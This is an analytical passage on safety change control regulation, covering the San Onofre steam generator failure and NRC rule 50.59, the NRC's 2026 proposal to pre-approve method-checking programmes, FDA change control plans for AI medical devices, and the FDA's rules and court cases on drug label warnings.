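On 31 January 2012, operators at Unit 3 detected a leak from one steam generator tube and shut the reactor down. The unit had run for about 11 months with its new generators. Edison estimated that the leak exposed a member of the public to 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. Inspectors found that more than 100 of the unit's tubes had rubbed against one another, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests, so they could have burst in some accidents. Unit 2, which was already down for refuelling, had unexpected wear where tubes touched the bars that held them, and two of its tubes had rubbed together.

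Water and steam flowing past a tube can make it vibrate, and above a certain speed the flow adds energy to the vibration faster than the tube can lose it. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. Designers fitted bars to stop the U-shaped tops of the tubes from swinging sideways, out of the plane of the U, and assumed that this would also stop movement within the plane. At San Onofre the bars pressed too lightly on the tubes to do so. Mitsubishi's model also gave incorrect results for the flow, so the tubes had much less margin against instability than its engineers believed. Dapas and colleagues knew of no earlier case of this in-plane movement in any steam generator.

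Edison asked in October 2012 to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's restart review amounted to a licence amendment, which would have allowed the public to ask for a hearing. On 7 June Edison announced that it would close both units permanently. It did not give the NRC a reason in its formal letter. The NRC's commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

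The NRC found that Edison had broken the agency's design control rules by failing to check the design adequately, and rated the violation at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance. A former head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that it was not the agency's job to make sure an operator bought good generators. That is a fair description of the financial loss, but it is less convincing about the tubes that failed the pressure tests, because the NRC's own inspection team had called the loss of tube integrity "a serious safety issue".

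### Whether the rule required prior approval

NRC (2012) told Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the committee that oversees the agency, that the team investigating the leak was re-examining whether Edison had needed an amendment. The Inspector General found that the team never documented an overall answer, though it identified two changes of method that Edison had not properly justified. One was a switch of stress-analysis programs from ANSYS to ABAQUS. The rule allows such a switch without approval only if the NRC has approved the new method for the "intended application". The inspectors closed the matter because people had used ABAQUS in "similar" applications, which is a looser test, and cited Edison for a minor record-keeping violation. The regional office later defended the decision by pointing to the NRC's approval of ABAQUS for pipe-rupture calculations at the Comanche Peak plant.

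This criterion did not apply to the model that miscalculated the flow, because San Onofre's final safety analysis report (FSAR) did not include the method engineers had used to model the flow in the original generators. The inspector who examined the point said, "if the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it."

The NRC had done little to keep that baseline reliable. Edison submitted six updates of its safety analysis report between 2001 and 2011, but the agency could document reviews of only two, and neither review mentioned the changes Edison had made under 50.59. Reviews were also late at other plants. The Inspector General's staff checked updates from 21 plants and found that NRC project managers had reviewed five within the required 90 days and nine after more than a year. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office said that Edison's updated report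 also left out many changes the company had made to the old steam generators over 25 years.

The same official gave the clearest argument that Edison had needed an amendment. He thought the combination of harsh flow conditions and weak tube supports had more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction, which is the rule's second criterion. He said Edison had known that some of its flow velocity figures looked wrong and had accepted them as a matter of engineering judgement. Some of his colleagues agreed that the replacement met the criterion but thought it unfair to blame Edison for what it could not have known. Others thought the replacement did not meet the criterion. The official said he was judging in hindsight and could not speak to what people knew in 2009 or 2010.

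Dapas and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Edison's decision not to seek approval was consistent with the rule. NRC repeated this in its decision on the Friends of the Earth petition, although it held that the group's request for an order was moot because the plant would never restart. The petition board accepted that the Inspector General had found shortcomings in Edison's documents, but saw no need for the further work that would "conclusively determine" whether they would have required an amendment. NRC's conclusion therefore rests on inspections in 2012 whose leader told the Inspector General that his team might have missed something.

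Judging by how the generators behaved, the change clearly raised the likelihood of a malfunction. But the rule's test depends only on what an operator can reasonably conclude before making a change. The incomplete evidence does not establish whether Edison needed an amendment under that test. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office told investigators in 2014 that he could not determine whether it did.

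### Whether a review would have caught the flaw

An operator can break the rule by making a safe change, or follow it and still install something defective. Dapas and his co-authors wrote that the 50.59 evaluation had no bearing on the design error that caused the leak, because operators are supposed to verify a design before they apply the rule. That is true of the cause, but it does not show whether NRC specialists would have noticed the problem if Edison had applied for an amendment.

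NRC officials disagreed about that too. The acting head of the reactor office doubted that his staff would have found the flaw. So did the current deputy administrator of the regional office, who said that reviewers may accept the output of an operator's model and would not discover an error in the model. The technical evidence mostly supports their doubts. Industry practice did not address in-plane instability when Mitsubishi designed the generators, and the NRC's own review manual gave few specifics on vibration in steam generator tubes.

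The head of the regional office at the time of the leak thought reviewers would have asked about the steam generators' void fraction, which they could have done without knowing anything about in-plane instability. Void fraction is the share of the flow that is steam rather than water, and a high value is one sign of harsh conditions for the tubes. He said San Onofre's acceptance criterion was 95 per cent, when no other plant was above 90. Dapas and colleagues give his view some support. They found that conditions in the new generators were probably outside the range of successful experience, and recommended that reviewers check for this in future.

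A review would therefore have had a fair chance of raising the right question, but it probably would not have predicted the failure. Whether the question would have stopped the project depends on Edison's answer. Edison would have relied on Mitsubishi's calculations, which were wrong, and no regulation set a maximum void fraction.

### Who sorted the change

Edison wanted the replacement, specified a design that would need no approval, and then decided that it needed none. The supplier's contract required it to justify the same conclusion. NRC investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information. But the incentive to avoid approval could have influenced honest people too, particularly when they judged the replacement to be an improvement. They were right about corrosion, since by 2015 no American plant had reported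 any in tubes of the new alloy. The failure came from vibration, which Edison thought it had also reduced by redesigning the bars.

The NRC staff saw no safety concern in designing a change to avoid prior approval, because a change that satisfies the criteria does not increase risk more than minimally. But that defence assumes that the operator has applied the criteria correctly, and outsiders seldom check. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that each reactor averaged about 475 screenings and five evaluations per year, so a plant with two reactors would complete some 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations between triennial inspections. The 2009 team read eight evaluations and 15 changes that Edison had screened out. The steam generator package was one of the eight evaluations, but a new inspector who spent two or three days reading it did not find its gaps.

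The case does not show that the rule generally fails. The former head of the reactor office said that the other steam generator replacements under 50.59 had caused no such trouble, and that a review of 12 years of inspections had counted 138 findings, all of low safety significance. The inspection findings are weaker evidence than the other replacements, because light inspection would also produce few serious findings. The NRC left the rule as it was and planned more training and clearer guidance. The former head of the regional office wanted it to consider requiring an amendment for any change to a major component of the reactor coolant system, so that operators would no longer decide which of those changes needed prior approval.

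## Approving the analysis process in advance

The flow model that misled the designers of San Onofre's steam generators was a method of evaluation. A new method, like a research finding, changes what people believe about a risk without changing the equipment. The NRC's treatment of methods is therefore a closer precedent for research findings than its treatment of pumps and valves. The agency now reviews many new methods one at a time. In July 2026 it proposed instead to approve an operator's process for checking methods and let the operator adopt later methods without review.

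### The present rule on methods

Seven of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 concern accidents, malfunctions and physical barriers. Under the remaining one, an operator needs prior approval to depart from a method of evaluation that its safety analysis report describes. If the operator alters an element of the method, such as an assumption about how fast steam condenses, it needs approval unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". If it switches to a different method, it needs approval unless the NRC has already approved the new one for the intended application. (Operators licensed under Part 53 may also use a revised method that an NRC-approved consensus standard allows.)

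A conservative result is closer to the safety limit, so it shows less margin. In an invented example, a containment building has a pressure limit of 60 pounds per square inch (psi), and the method in the safety analysis report gives a peak of 50 psi after a coolant pipe bursts. The operator then revises one element of the method. If the revised method gives 54 psi, the calculated margin falls from 10 psi to 6, and the operator may adopt the revision without approval. If it gives 44 psi, the margin rises to 16, and the operator needs approval, although the building's strength has not changed. A result of 50.2 psi would probably count as essentially the same, because that phrase covers differences within the margin of error for the type of analysis under the industry handbook that the NRC endorsed.

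The NRC reviews a method that gives a more reassuring result because the operator could later use up the extra margin with a change the agency might never review. Suppose the operator adopts the method that gives 44 psi and later fits much smaller fan coolers, which add 12 psi to the calculated peak. The new peak is 56 psi, which is still within the limit, so the operator needs no approval under the criterion on barrier limits. Under the original method, the same coolers would have brought the peak to 62 psi, and the operator would have had to apply for approval. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposal, the commission wanted in 1999 to keep oversight of the margins and cautious assumptions on which it had based each licence, so it gave operators "only a small degree of flexibility" where results moved away from the limit.

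This part of 50.59 comes closest to testing only whether a change is in the cautious direction, but which direction is cautious depends on the question. When engineers ask whether the containment building will hold, the cautious assumption is high pressure. When they ask how quickly emergency cooling water refills the core, the cautious assumption is low pressure, because the core refills more slowly when the pressure around the reactor is low. An operator that raises its pressure figure from 50 psi to 54 is being more cautious about the building, but using 54 in the cooling calculation would be less cautious.

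The test also doesn't depend on accuracy. An operator may adopt a less accurate method without prior approval if its errors push the result toward the limit, but needs approval to use a more accurate one that puts the result further from the limit. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a paper that the NRC's acting executive director for operations sent to the commissioners, described the rule as a threshold for approval, not a test of safety.

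Operators can also escape the criterion by leaving a method out of the safety analysis report, as the San Onofre case showed. An operator who could delete a method's description could then change the method freely. In 1997 the NRC staff were already worried about operators deleting material they thought unneeded or unimportant. Thompson wrote that no established policy governed such deletions, and that the staff's position was that operators could remove material only as a direct result of a change to the plant or its procedures.

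### Comparing before and after with the same method

Operators often alter a plant and update their analysis software within the same few years, so it can be unclear which results to compare. In 1997 the NRC staff expected better knowledge and more computing power to produce methods that would "more accurately predict the actual plant response". But they held that an operator could not decide whether a change needed approval by comparing results from two different methods. The operator had to use the new method to analyse the plant both with and without the change, and the method had to be valid, for instance because the NRC had already approved it.

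Suppose the plant in the example fits slightly smaller coolers. The table gives the calculated peak pressure in psi.

| Method used | Before the new coolers | After the new coolers | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method for both | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| New method for both | 44 | 48 | +4 |
| Original before, new after | 50 | 48 | −2 |

Both methods show that the smaller coolers raise the pressure by 4 psi. If the operator compares the old figure in its report with a new figure from its current software, the pressure appears to have fallen by 2 psi, and the file records a loosening change as an improvement. The mixed comparison adds together two separate effects:

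*apparent change* = *effect of the coolers* + *effect of the method*,

which here is 4 + (−6) = −2.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The old figure is already in the report, and engineers naturally run new calculations on the software they have. To compare correctly, they must also model the coolers they are about to scrap, which can look like wasted work.

Using the same method before and after a change cancels the method's errors only if they are about the same size in both cases. A model fitted to the old equipment may perform badly on the new. At San Onofre, a before-and-after comparison could have used one flow model consistently and still been badly wrong.

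The method can affect the limit as well as the result. When the rule still included a margin of safety criterion, the staff measured that margin from the acceptance limit, the value the NRC had accepted when it licensed the plant. Where the NRC had not stated a limit, Thompson explained, the staff used the value calculated in the safety analysis report. In that case, the 50 psi would have been the limit, and an operator who recalculated it with a new method would have changed the limit the NRC used to judge later changes.

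### The quantitative risk route

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would add two options to 50.59. The first, a new paragraph 50.59(e), would let operators use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change stays below the "more than a minimal increase" threshold. This type of model traces the combinations of failures that could lead to a severe accident and estimates how often each would occur. Operators would look at how the plant change affects two of the model's outputs, the frequency of reactor core damage and the frequency of a large, early release of radioactive material.

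The operator could use this route only if its model fully covered the proposed change and the NRC had accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. Operators could still use engineering judgement instead. In the NRC's text, the route applies only to the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction, although POWER described it as also covering the consequences of accidents. The dose formula would not change.

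The new route could give a different answer from the present one. Suppose an accident happens once in 1,000 years of operation and a change would double that. An engineer might well call the doubling discernible and apply for an amendment. But if the plant's safety systems would fail to prevent core damage in only one such accident in 10,000, the change adds

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

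to the yearly frequency of core damage. The NRC's guide to risk-informed licence amendments, on which the proposal draws, treats an increase below one in a million as very small, so the operator could probably go ahead.

That answer is reasonable if the safety systems are as reliable as the model assumes. It also treats different accidents as interchangeable, because core damage frequency is a total. A change that made one accident more frequent and another less frequent could lower the total, whereas at present the increase in either accident is enough to require approval. The condition about defence in depth limits this, but engineers will have to judge whether a change meets it. The calculation would not have helped much at San Onofre either, because a risk model built on past failures would probably have missed a kind of vibration that was new to the industry.

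### Approving the checks instead of the method

Under the second option, the NRC would let an operator adopt a new method of evaluation without an amendment, provided it followed an approved programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its predictions with measurements, such as pressures recorded in a scaled-down test vessel. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the results could be from the truth.

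Under a proposed new section, 10 CFR 50.221, the operator would choose which models its programme covered and explain how it would show that each was credible, with more demanding checks where an error would carry more risk. The NRC would review and approve that process. When the operator later revised a method, it would carry out the checks, confirm that the method met the approved criteria, and start using the revised version. In the containment example, an operator with an approved programme could adopt the result of 44 psi without further NRC approval.

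An approved programme would not let an operator freely revise every calculation in its report. The NRC rejected a single generic process because the physics, assumptions and uncertainties vary too much between reactor technologies. The NRC would have to approve a tailored process for each method of evaluation, and the operator would save effort only on later revisions.

For those revisions, though, the NRC would no longer consider which way the result had moved. It describes an approved programme as a new licensing basis that concerns how operators select and apply methods, rather than the characteristics of a specific method and its built-in caution. A good argument for this is that older methods stay safe by relying on many worst-case assumptions, and nobody knows quite how much margin those assumptions contain. A modern method might give a best estimate of 40 psi with an uncertainty of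 4 psi, so the operator would report 44 psi. The resulting margin of 16 psi could be better supported than the old margin of 10 psi.

But operators can already adopt an altered element without approval when the result is conservative or essentially the same. For altered elements, the new route would therefore matter only when the result moved away from the limit. The proposal would exempt the results that the NRC singled out for review in 1999.

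### The agency's reasons and the state of the proposal

The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from using better tools, because they must pay for a licence amendment to make a change that may improve the analysis. It adds that advanced reactors have little operating data when it first licenses them. Some developers are building test reactors to gather data, and under the present rule they would need a full review each time they used the data to improve a model.

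On 8 July, the NRC presented its case to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body that advises it on proposed safety standards. According to the NRC's transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards* (2026), Mike Franovich, a senior executive behind the rulemaking, said the commission had put restrictions in the last version of 50.59 because risk assessment and simulation were then immature. He said both had since advanced considerably and that outside experts had reviewed the risk models operating plants use. This supports the risk route for existing plants better than the methods route for new designs, which the NRC itself says lack the data needed for a mature model.

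The NRC also notes that the FDA issued guidance in November 2023 on assessing the credibility of computer models, and that the aviation industry is developing its own standard. Neither goes as far as the NRC proposes. The FDA's guidance covers models that companies include in device submissions, so FDA reviewers still receive the results, and the aviation standard is unfinished.

The NRC estimates that the package of 17 measures would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7 per cent a year. How much of that comes from 50.59 will depend on how many operators find an approved programme worth the effort. POWER reported that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, acknowledged that risk-informed programmes could be available but difficult to use in practice.

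The current rule still applies. The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to the American Nuclear Society. Nieh hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in early October the agency finalised a different rule, which lets applicants reuse data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. It also reports that the agency called this rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the executive order.

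Some commenters on the data rule feared that it would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule allowed the agency to skip an independent review. It could not say the same of methods adopted under 50.221, because that section is meant to spare the NRC from reviewing each one.

### The FDA's change control plans for AI devices

The FDA already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. An AI-enabled device, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan, can improve when its maker trains it on more examples. Under the ordinary rules for most such devices, the maker must send the FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the change is an improvement. A company that often retrains its software could spend much of its time waiting for permission to improve it.

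Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission. The section covers medical devices generally, but the FDA's December 2024 guidance deals with those that use AI.

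The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the pass marks for each test.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

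Suppose the stroke software works with two makes of scanner, and the company plans to extend it to a third. Its protocol might require the retrained software to find at least 90 per cent of strokes on scans from the new machine, using test scans not used in training, and to do no worse than before on the other two. If the software finds 92 per cent and passes the other tests, the company may release it and keep a record, but it may not release software that finds only 87 per cent. The company cannot simply lower the pass mark to 85, because the FDA would have to authorise the altered plan. It also needs a new submission if it wants the software to look for tumours, since the changes in a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

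Congress also guarded against drift. The original device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell a weak product on the promise of later updates. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since modified under the plan. Under 50.59, by contrast, each change an operator makes becomes part of the baseline for the next.

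An FDA plan is narrower than the programme the NRC has in mind. The manufacturer names its changes beforehand, whereas a nuclear operator would get approval for a way of judging methods that it may not yet have thought of. The manufacturer can also test its software directly, by counting the strokes it misses. A nuclear operator can't break a coolant pipe in a working reactor to check whether the pressure reaches 44 psi, so it must rely on smaller experiments and on arguments about how they scale up. The FDA protocol also keeps a direction test, because the changed software must do no worse than before, and the NRC's description of its credibility criteria doesn't include such a test.

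### One review for many results

Approving a process in advance saves the NRC a great deal of review time. Suppose operators would make 100 changes of method over ten years, and the NRC would take 200 hours to review each one, or 20,000 hours in total. If the agency instead spent 2,000 hours reviewing one process that covers all of them, ten times as long as it would have spent on any single method, it would still save 90% of the time.

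But errors are distributed differently when the process is approved in advance. Suppose 2 per cent of new methods are seriously flawed and reviewers, checking each method, catch half of the flaws. On average, one flawed method in 100 gets through. Now suppose the approved process has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that spoils every result produced under it, and no other faults. The average is still one flawed method in 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none are flawed and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are.

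For a nuclear plant, a rare mistake in the checking process is worse than the average suggests. Defence in depth works because the layers of protection are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but one such mistake could affect the analysis of several layers at once. It would also be harder to notice because the results would agree with each other. But engineers who find the mistake know where to look for its other effects, provided that the operator has recorded which results came from the process.

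The NRC officials' doubts about San Onofre suggest that reviewing methods one by one is not a strong safeguard either. A reviewer with ten times as long to study how the designers checked their models might have asked whether they had ever tested those models in conditions as harsh as those inside the new generators. This supports the NRC's proposal, but only if the agency spends the extra time.

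The earlier quarry calculation showed that a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive review. An error in a process that governs 100 later results could affect all of them, so the process deserves far more review than a single method would. Its reviewers must also be able to see what is missing as well as what is wrong. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the staff the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. A shortage of reviewers makes approval in advance attractive but also makes careless approval more likely.

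## Adding and removing warnings on drug labels

The FDA's change control plans for AI devices settle in advance which updates a manufacturer may make. The agency has long used a simpler rule for prescription drug labels, which depends mostly on the direction of the change. A manufacturer may add a warning on the day it notifies the FDA, but needs prior approval to remove one. This looks much like the quarry's speed limit, except that the FDA also requires evidence before a manufacturer adds a warning, and the written rule requires prior approval in both directions for the most prominent part of the label.

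A drug's label includes the sticker on the bottle and the long document that tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what harm it can do. The FDA approves the exact text when it approves the drug, so the label is both a safeguard and the baseline for later changes.

### What a manufacturer may change at once

Under section 314.70 of the FDA's rules, a label change needs prior approval unless an exception applies. Editorial corrections can wait for the next annual report. The exception that matters for safety is the "changes being effected" supplement, a supplement being a request to amend an existing approval. Once the FDA has received it, the manufacturer may ship the drug with the new label without waiting for an answer. In the August 2026 text in the eCFR, a manufacturer with newly acquired information may use this route to:

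- add or strengthen a warning, a precaution, an adverse reaction or a contraindication (a situation in which doctors should not use the drug);
- add or strengthen a statement about abuse, dependence, psychological effects or overdose;
- add or strengthen an instruction on dosage or administration that is intended to make the drug safer to use;
- delete a false, misleading or unsupported use or claim of effectiveness;
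- make any other label change that the FDA specifically asks it to submit this way.

Suppose a company learns that its painkiller damages the liver in heavy drinkers. It can add a warning immediately. If a better study two years later finds that the drug doesn't cause this damage, the company must apply to remove the warning and wait for an answer, because the list of changes allowed without prior approval doesn't include deleting a warning.

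The first four items are all tightening changes. Even removing an unsupported claim, which shortens the label, is cautious because the claim encourages people to take a drug that may not help them. The third item depends on what the manufacturer intends, which is a weaker test than the effect of the change. For example, a company might lower the maximum dose to protect patients' kidneys and leave some of them with too little of the drug to control their illness.

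The last item allows changes in either direction, so the FDA could use it to ask a manufacturer to drop a warning immediately. The direction test therefore limits manufacturers but not the FDA, which matters for the hormone products described at the end of this section.

### Where adding a warning still needs approval

Since 2006 the labels of newer drugs have opened with a summary called "Highlights of Prescribing Information". Manufacturers need prior approval to change the Highlights, even to add a warning, except for minor changes such as the revision date. The FDA's original reason was that a long, complicated document is hard to summarize well in a few lines. Almost any change to a Medication Guide, the leaflet that the agency requires for patients taking certain drugs, also needs prior approval.

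By 2013 the FDA had concluded that the restriction on the Highlights was unnecessary. In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register that November, it explained that when a manufacturer asked about such a change, the agency typically waived the restriction or requested the change under the last item on the list. It also acknowledged that the restriction could delay the most important safety information, such as a new contraindication or a boxed warning (one set in a box because the risk may lead to death or serious injury). The FDA proposed removing the restriction but never did, and the 2026 text still contains it. The rule as written is slower for the most serious warnings than for lesser ones, and the FDA makes up for this case by case.

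Some drugs also come with an FDA-approved risk management programme, such as one requiring regular liver tests. The manufacturer may strengthen the label's warning about liver damage immediately if the programme stays the same. If the new warning would change the programme, for instance by requiring more frequent tests, it needs prior approval. The extra tests would probably tighten the safeguards, but they would change what doctors and pharmacies have to do.

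### What happens if the FDA refuses

The FDA reviews each of these supplements after the new label is in use, and may accept the change, reject it or ask for different wording. If the FDA decides that a supplement did not qualify for the immediate route, it converts the supplement into an ordinary request for prior approval. The manufacturer must then stop distributing the drug with the revised label and go back to the old one. According to the 2013 notice, this involves restoring the previous text on the company's website, asking for it to be restored in the FDA's online collection of labels, and packing the old leaflet with the drug as soon as feasible or at the next printing.

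A warning can reach doctors and later be removed without anyone having shown that it was wrong, since the FDA may have objected only to the strength of the evidence. The regulation does not include the procedure for reversing a label change, because the relevant paragraph covers drugs made with a *manufacturing* change that the agency disapproves. The FDA called the procedure for labels its longstanding practice and proposed adding it to the rule in 2013, but the paragraph had not changed by August 2026.

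### The evidence a new warning needs

The route began in 1965 as an FDA policy of not enforcing the approval requirement against certain safety changes, which the agency wanted in effect "at the earliest possible time". In 1985 the agency stressed that it meant the route as a narrow exception. FDA's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) added to the rule two conditions that the agency described as its existing practice.

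The first condition is that the change must reflect "newly acquired information", meaning data or analyses that the FDA has not already received. A new analysis of old data qualifies if it shows a different type of risk, or a more severe or more frequent one, than earlier submissions did. Suppose a company has sent the FDA ten reports of liver damage. Sending the same reports again would not justify a new warning, but an analysis that combined them with sales figures and found the damage to be twice as common as previously reported would. Information that the company knew about but never submitted also counts as new. Excluding it would have stopped companies from warning people because they had been slow to tell the FDA, though including it can seem to reward poor reporting.

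The second condition is some evidence of a causal link between the drug and the harm. A warning or precaution requires "reasonable evidence" of the link, and an entry in the list of adverse reactions requires "some basis to believe" it exists. The evidence need not prove the link or even make it more likely than not. The FDA declined to define the standard more precisely and advised companies in doubt to consult the agency.

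The agency wanted to require evidence for new warnings because it thought a label could contain too many. It argued that excessive warnings may deter people from using a drug that would help them, or may overshadow more important warnings. Labels list boxed warnings first, followed by contraindications, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions, so doctors can tell roughly how much to worry about a risk from where it appears. That ranking would lose its meaning if manufacturers could add every suspected risk. Nuclear operators face no similar evidence requirement for most changes that tighten safety. A spare pump does not usually make the other pumps less effective, but each extra warning takes some of a doctor's attention away from the others.

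Several of the roughly 20 commenters thought the standard would make it harder for companies to warn. One pointed out that establishing a causal link can take a large, specially designed trial, and that a company reluctant to warn could delay by claiming it was not allowed to. Others suggested two thresholds, a higher one for when a company *must* warn and a lower one for when it *may*. The FDA refused because it reads the law as setting both a "floor" and a "ceiling", so that a company can be liable for an unsubstantiated warning as well as a missing one.

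Taken literally, a single threshold forbids a manufacturer from adding a warning when the evidence falls below it and requires a warning when the evidence is above it, with possible criminal penalties for failing to update the label. The evidence is seldom clear enough to apply the rule that strictly, so in practice a company has some discretion near the threshold. The commenters' lower threshold would have made this discretion official and suited a drug whose dangers were just emerging, but it would also have allowed the speculative warnings that worried the FDA. Which approach is better depends on how often excessive warnings put patients off, and the agency gave no figures for that.

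### Warnings the FDA orders

Until 2007 the FDA could ask a manufacturer to add a warning but could not require it. Negotiations were often long, according to FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2012). If they failed, the agency's few options were to start withdrawing the drug's approval, which would hurt the patients who benefited from it, to issue its own public notice, or to treat the drug as misbranded and take enforcement action.

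In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes. The FDA now sends the manufacturer a letter with its proposed wording, and the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a revised label or explain why no change is warranted. If they disagree, they have up to 30 more days to discuss it, unless the FDA extends the period. Within 15 days after that period ends, the FDA decides and can issue an order.

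If the manufacturer accepts the FDA's wording exactly and the letter concerns only its own drug, the change takes effect when the FDA receives the supplement. If the letter covers a whole class of drugs, the change takes effect after 30 days unless another company's counterproposal holds it up. Any departure from the FDA's text needs prior approval, even one that makes the warning stronger. The need for prior approval therefore depends on whether the manufacturer accepts the FDA's wording, not on whether the change strengthens or weakens the warning.

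### How permission to warn became a duty

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery, where it causes irreversible gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Letting the drug drip in from a hanging bag of saline would have almost eliminated the danger. The label warned about arteries and advised using a working drip line for any irritant drug, but it did not specifically warn about the risks of IV push. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

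Wyeth argued that state law could not punish it for using a label the FDA had approved. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a state claim fails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Wyeth could have obeyed both by adding a stronger warning through the immediate route. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier injections had ended in gangrene and amputation, and the court thought Wyeth could have analysed the accumulating reports and acted on them. The majority called it a "central premise" of federal drug regulation that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times.

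Wyeth's best evidence was its correspondence with the FDA. In 1987 the agency suggested new wording about arterial injection, and in 1988 Wyeth submitted a label with that wording. The FDA did not reply for eight years, and then told Wyeth to keep the current text. The dissenting justices saw this as a sign that the agency would have refused a stronger warning. The majority relied on the Vermont courts' finding that the 1988 wording was different but no stronger, and that neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given much thought to IV push. It held that a company in this position escapes liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change.

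The FDA had supported Wyeth, and in the preamble to its 2008 rule it had repeated its view that such lawsuits conflict with its decisions. The court gave the agency's similar 2006 statement no deference, partly because the FDA had announced it without asking for comments. The justices also doubted that the FDA would punish a company for warning too much, since neither Wyeth nor the government could name a case in which the agency had taken enforcement action against a company for strengthening a warning under the rule.

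Because Wyeth was free to add a warning without prior approval, a jury could ask why it had not done so. The company would have had a much better defence if the rule had required prior approval for both adding and removing warnings. The ruling gives manufacturers a reason to warn early, which is useful when they would otherwise wait. But it also pushes them towards the excessive warnings that the FDA wanted to prevent, since warning too little may lead to a jury trial, while warning too much probably leads only to a letter from the agency.

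### Generic manufacturers

Two years later, in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name drugs and must by federal law carry matching labels. Gladys Mensing and other patients had taken generic metoclopramide, and claimed that its makers should have warned more strongly of tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that can follow long use. The FDA told the court that a generic manufacturer could use the immediate route only to match a change in the brand's label or to follow the agency's instructions. The court ruled 5–4 that the companies could not both keep the same label and strengthen it, so the patients' claims failed.

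A patient's right to sue therefore came to depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or the generic version. According to the FDA's 2013 figures, generics made up about 80 per cent of all drugs dispensed, and about 94 per cent where a generic existed. The agency thought the decision also gave generic companies less reason to look for new dangers. Brand manufacturers sometimes stop selling a drug after generics arrive, which can leave no company on the market with both the power to add a warning and a legal reason to do so.

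The 2013 proposal would have let generic manufacturers add warnings immediately, as brand manufacturers could. A company that learned of a new danger would have changed its own label, told the FDA, and sent its evidence to the brand manufacturer. Labels for identical drugs would have differed for a while. The FDA would have listed the pending changes on a web page and then decided on one wording for everyone. The other generic companies would have had 30 days to submit that wording.

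The agency expected about 15 companies to file about 20 of these supplements a year, at a net cost to society of between $4,237 and $25,852 annually. This estimate covers preparing and reviewing supplements but not lawsuits, although the FDA acknowledged that the rule might end the protection that the 2011 decision had given generic companies. The prospect of losing it alarmed them. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels* reports that the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, said in December 2018 that manufacturers feared "significant new burdens and liabilities", and that the agency had heard arguments that generic prices might rise.

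The FDA withdrew the proposal on 14 December 2018. Food Engineering's *FDA withdraws proposed rule on labeling for approved drugs, biological products* reports that the agency said it would rather use its resources on other ways of telling doctors about new risks. Section 314.70 has not been amended since 2016, so the manufacturers of most of the medicines Americans take still cannot strengthen a warning on their own. Whether a change adds or removes a warning is not the deciding factor for them either, because their labels must match so that pharmacists can substitute one version for another.

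### What counts as a refusal

The "clear evidence" standard left open how a company could show that the FDA would have rejected a warning. The test case involved Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax, which slows the breakdown of old bone. This protects against ordinary fractures, but it may also stop tiny cracks in the thigh bone from healing, and the bone can then break with little or no force. Merck's scientists discussed this possibility in 1990 and 1991, before the drug was approved, and the company told the FDA about it. The 1995 label did not mention the risk, perhaps because it was still theoretical.

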